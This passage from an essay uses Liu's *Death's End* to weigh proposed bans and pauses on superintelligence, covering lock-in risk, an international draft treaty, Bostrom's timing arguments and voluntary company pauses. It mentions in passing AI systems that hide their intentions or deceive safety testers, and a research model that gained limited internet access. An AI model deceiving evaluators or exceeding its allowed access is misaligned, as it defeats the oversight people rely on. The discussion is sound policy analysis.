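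Liu could have written a different ending without changing anything the lawmakers knew. If the attacker had sent a photoid, the bunkers might have saved nearly everyone, and readers would remember Wade as the man who almost started a war over a machine nobody needed. If one of Wade's test flights had caught a stranger's attention, the ban would seem wise but too late. The law is equally sensible on the day it passes in both of these versions and in the published one. Whether it was a good law depends on how likely each ending was, and readers cannot learn that from the novel, because writers choose endings for their effect rather than their likelihood. Reading *Death's End* therefore gives no reason to change one's estimate of how often such bans do more harm than good.

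Berard compares the way Liu sets up Cheng Xin's decisions to the death traps in a horror film. The builder of a trap decides what options the victim has, and Liu has described how he might change the options in one of his own stories. At the panel in March 2026 he said that when he wrote *The Wandering Earth*, an earlier story in which the Sun threatens to destroy the planet, people had only two choices, to flee in ships or to move the Earth itself. If he rewrote it now, he would add a more obvious one, uploading everybody into computers, since the whole of humanity would then fit into a very small machine. Putting that machine aboard a lightspeed ship would end most of the quarrel over Escapism, because nobody would have to stay behind, so the dilemma that readers argue about depends on Liu having left uploading out.

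A story can still show how something might happen. Some readers may not have considered before reading the novel that a ban on a dangerous technology could block the discovery of a defense against the danger that prompted it, and they can now check for that possibility. But Sunstein's warning about dangers that come easily to mind applies to readers too, and the Sun going flat is an unusually vivid example. Finding out how often real prohibitions have had this effect requires counting them, including the unremarkable ones that worked.

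## What the story can and cannot say about banning advanced AI

Readers who take political lessons from *Death's End* mostly apply them to nations, elites or gender. Chau (2024), in *The Three Body Problem and The Fairy Tales of Yun Tianming*, reads the fairy tales as a veiled comment on China and America, with the painter standing for American-style character assassination. He also thinks the novel shows humanity "repeatedly saved by individual geniuses and doomed by social consensus", a view that would make anyone suspicious of a popular ban. People are now debating a real ban with stakes as high as the novel's, on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The arguments on both sides resemble parts of Liu's story but don't depend on it.

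### A pause that nobody lifts

The argument closest to the story is that a worldwide pause on AI, even one meant to last months, could become indefinite. Some moratoriums end quickly, like the one biologists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Others become law, and many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending.

An AI pause could become permanent in several ways. Legislators might ban the technology outright, or keep extending a temporary halt. Regulators might also tighten the rules until nobody could comply, even though building AI remained legal. Critics of a pause cite nuclear power as a precedent for the last two. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that became part of a complete phase-out, and American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Germany is a weaker example than it seems, because it had already legislated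 a phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only the year before the accident.

Two features of AI could make a pause especially hard to lift. If the law requires proof that a system is safe, and the main fear is a system that hides its intentions, developers may be unable to provide that proof for decades. Chips also keep getting cheaper while training is paused, so the first developers allowed to resume could build much stronger systems very quickly. Lawmakers would expect this jump and become more reluctant to lift the pause each year. The novel describes the opposite problem, in which repeal came too late because the engines took decades to build.

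An indefinite pause would postpone whatever wealth and medical progress AI could bring, and would get harder to enforce. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so a policy that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Researchers also keep finding ways to train the same system with less computing. Eventually a government might have to monitor ordinary computers and programmers everywhere in the world. Critics fear that only a global police state could do this, and that after a few centuries its citizens might regard stagnation as natural.

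Defenders of a long pause answer that ordinary institutions have held back other technologies for about fifty years. The growth of American nuclear power, for example, was stopped without a police state. A handful of companies control several stages of advanced chip production, so regulators could start there, and progress in algorithms would probably slow once money and talent moved elsewhere. If people had to choose between a police state and ending the pause, they would probably end the pause. These replies are fairly convincing for a pause of a few decades, but less so for one lasting centuries. Even widely supported treaties have failed to stop determined states, as when the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after agreeing not to.

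The critics predict that a pause would be both too popular to lift and too hard to keep. Both could happen at once, since cautious countries might continue to obey a ban they no longer needed while a secret program elsewhere built the technology. Something similar happens on a small scale in the novel, where the lightspeed ban holds back everyone except Wade and, later, the hidden base on Mercury.

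### A ban with conditions

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to ban work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports building it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives reasons ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, distinguishes this call for a global ban from a 2023 letter's call for a temporary pause.

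Unlike the lightspeed law, the proposed ban includes conditions for lifting it. But the signatories do not say who would decide that a scientific consensus exists or how broad it must be. A determined minority of scientists might block consensus for decades, and the public could withhold support for reasons unrelated to safety.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns the idea into a draft treaty. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and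 monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone who owns more computing power than sixteen H100s, high-end AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

The treaty would also outlaw some research, because a limit on computing alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without approval. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

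Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for lifting the ban than the Statement does. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Lifting the ban would also require strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and agreement that the alignment methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want a treaty that could last for decades.

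### What a delay costs and buys

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for patience in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that cutting existential risk, the danger of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by one percentage point could justify delaying technology by more than ten million years. The argument assumes a long future. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, for example, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of extinction.

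This relies on several disputable assumptions. Welfare a billion years from now must count as much as welfare today, twice the resources must produce twice the value, and new people must fully make up for the loss of those who die waiting. The civilization that emerges must be as good as the one people could have built earlier. This last assumption is particularly weak for very long delays. Anyone who thinks human values are fragile enough for an AI to lose them should worry that a few million years of cultural change would erode them too.

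Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would raise this to 1,400, the figure for people who always faced the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

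(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to a third. Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a 97 percent risk, because the calculation ignores the option of waiting until AI is safer. When he adds that option, the best delay is usually under ten years, and it is longer only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

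In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that the paper's calculation assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem and has "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole of ethics but thinks its implications are worth working out. In a note on the paper, he adds that he left out the aim of minimizing existential risk, so the paper cannot show which date for superintelligence would be best overall.

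His two arguments are therefore compatible. With AI, as with the risky science in Clancy's model, concern for the species favors delay and concern for people now alive favors speed. The novel reverses this because a lightspeed ship carries a few people away from a disaster, while a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors anywhere. In the earlier notation, e is zero for AI, so if extinction is all that matters, a ban on AI is right whenever it lowers the risk.

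### Where the comparison breaks down

In the novel, the danger comes from outside observers, and a curvature drive merely attracts their attention. No experiment in the Solar System could show how likely the observers were to attack. With AI, people mainly fear what the system will do or what its users will do with it. Researchers can examine the system and may be able to make it safer, though a system that deceives them would undermine their tests.

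The danger in what AI might discover is a partial exception. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that any deep understanding of nature can serve both good and bad ends, so even a fully obedient AI could uncover cheap ways to cause mass death. His example of a hidden danger is Castle Bravo, the American bomb test of 1954. The designers expected six megatons and got fifteen, because a form of lithium they had thought inert fed the reaction. Liu's lawmakers were just as ignorant of what a trail could do, but their surprise would have been pleasant. The two examples don't show whether good or bad surprises are more common.

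In the novel, the banned ships also become the only means of escape once the foil arrives. People who delay AI would forgo cures, wealth and help against other threats, such as engineered pandemics. Tens of millions of people die each year, so even a short delay could mean a great many deaths if AI would have prevented them. But nobody has identified a coming disaster that only superintelligence could prevent, and there are other defenses against the known threats. Nielsen compares protection from engineered viruses to fire safety, on which Americans spend more than $300 billion a year, much of it on safer materials and fire detection. The strongest objection to the lightspeed ban, that it closed off the only escape, therefore has no clear counterpart in the case of AI.

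The resemblance is closer for the builders. One of Wade's ships could have exposed everyone in the Solar System, and one company that loses control of a superintelligence could endanger everyone on Earth. But AI developers would be among the victims, whereas travelers at lightspeed leave the danger behind. That should make developers more careful, but it does not stop a race if each expects someone else to build the system anyway.

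Liu's lawmakers also don't have to worry about rival states, because a single law covers all of humanity. A country that stops AI development today cannot be sure that other countries will stop too. Scher and colleagues, writing when the American lead was small, estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Both kinds of ban can also prevent people from gaining the knowledge they need to judge the ban. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AI of roughly human ability exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and pausing there. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because they think such a system might already be uncontrollable, and that even a well-behaved one might fail to solve alignment for its successors.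 They also warn that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The main question is how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If they can learn nearly everything they need, an early ban loses little. If the important problems appear only in the dangerous systems, the ban could prevent people from reaching the consensus required to lift it.

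### Ways out

Two AI companies paused or delayed some of their own work for weeks in 2026. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. A company that pauses voluntarily can restart whenever it likes and has a commercial reason to do so, so lock-in is hardly a concern, but the pause also does little to reassure rivals. OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can stop and start again within two weeks, but neither case is good evidence about whether governments would lift a treaty ban.

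A treaty could state in advance what would end it, as Scher and colleagues suggest, but somebody has to judge whether the conditions hold. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe still passes four tests out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a good reason to wait. Unlike a fixed delay, a policy that responds to such results can end earlier or later. It would require independent testers with access to the most closely guarded systems, and governments willing to act on bad results.

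Review dates would help with a different problem, which is that laws tend to survive when nobody has to defend them. The strictest version is a ban that expires unless governments renew it. But an expiry date would give every country a reason to stockpile chips and prepare research in advance, so inspections would have to tighten as the date approached. A compulsory review that leaves the ban in force unless governments vote to end it would weaken this incentive, but it could easily become a formality.

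The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, build narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and train medium-sized models by approved methods. It would also permit safety research, which is the most direct answer to the novel's ban on theoretical work. But work that makes an AI more obedient often makes it more useful too, and Nielsen thinks much alignment research speeds up the technology for this reason. Inspectors would have to decide which experiments counted as safety research. Scher and colleagues believe this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

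How easily a ban can be reversed also depends on what happens to the chips. If governments keep them, developers can resume soon after a ban ends, but a country that cheats can also move quickly. If governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, both for a cheater and for everyone else after a repeal. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips under inspection so that people can go on using current AI, even though this gives less warning of cheating.

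Each of these exits requires somebody to watch laboratories and data centers closely, and Nielsen points out that surveillance gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could aid authoritarian governments, but they think an unrestricted race is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. One possible safeguard is inspection that reveals only whether someone has broken a rule. Nielsen mentions work on checking nuclear warheads without exposing their design, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA while the sequences stay encrypted. He hopes such methods can protect people without requiring them to trust the authorities, but he does not think anyone yet knows how to build a whole system that way.
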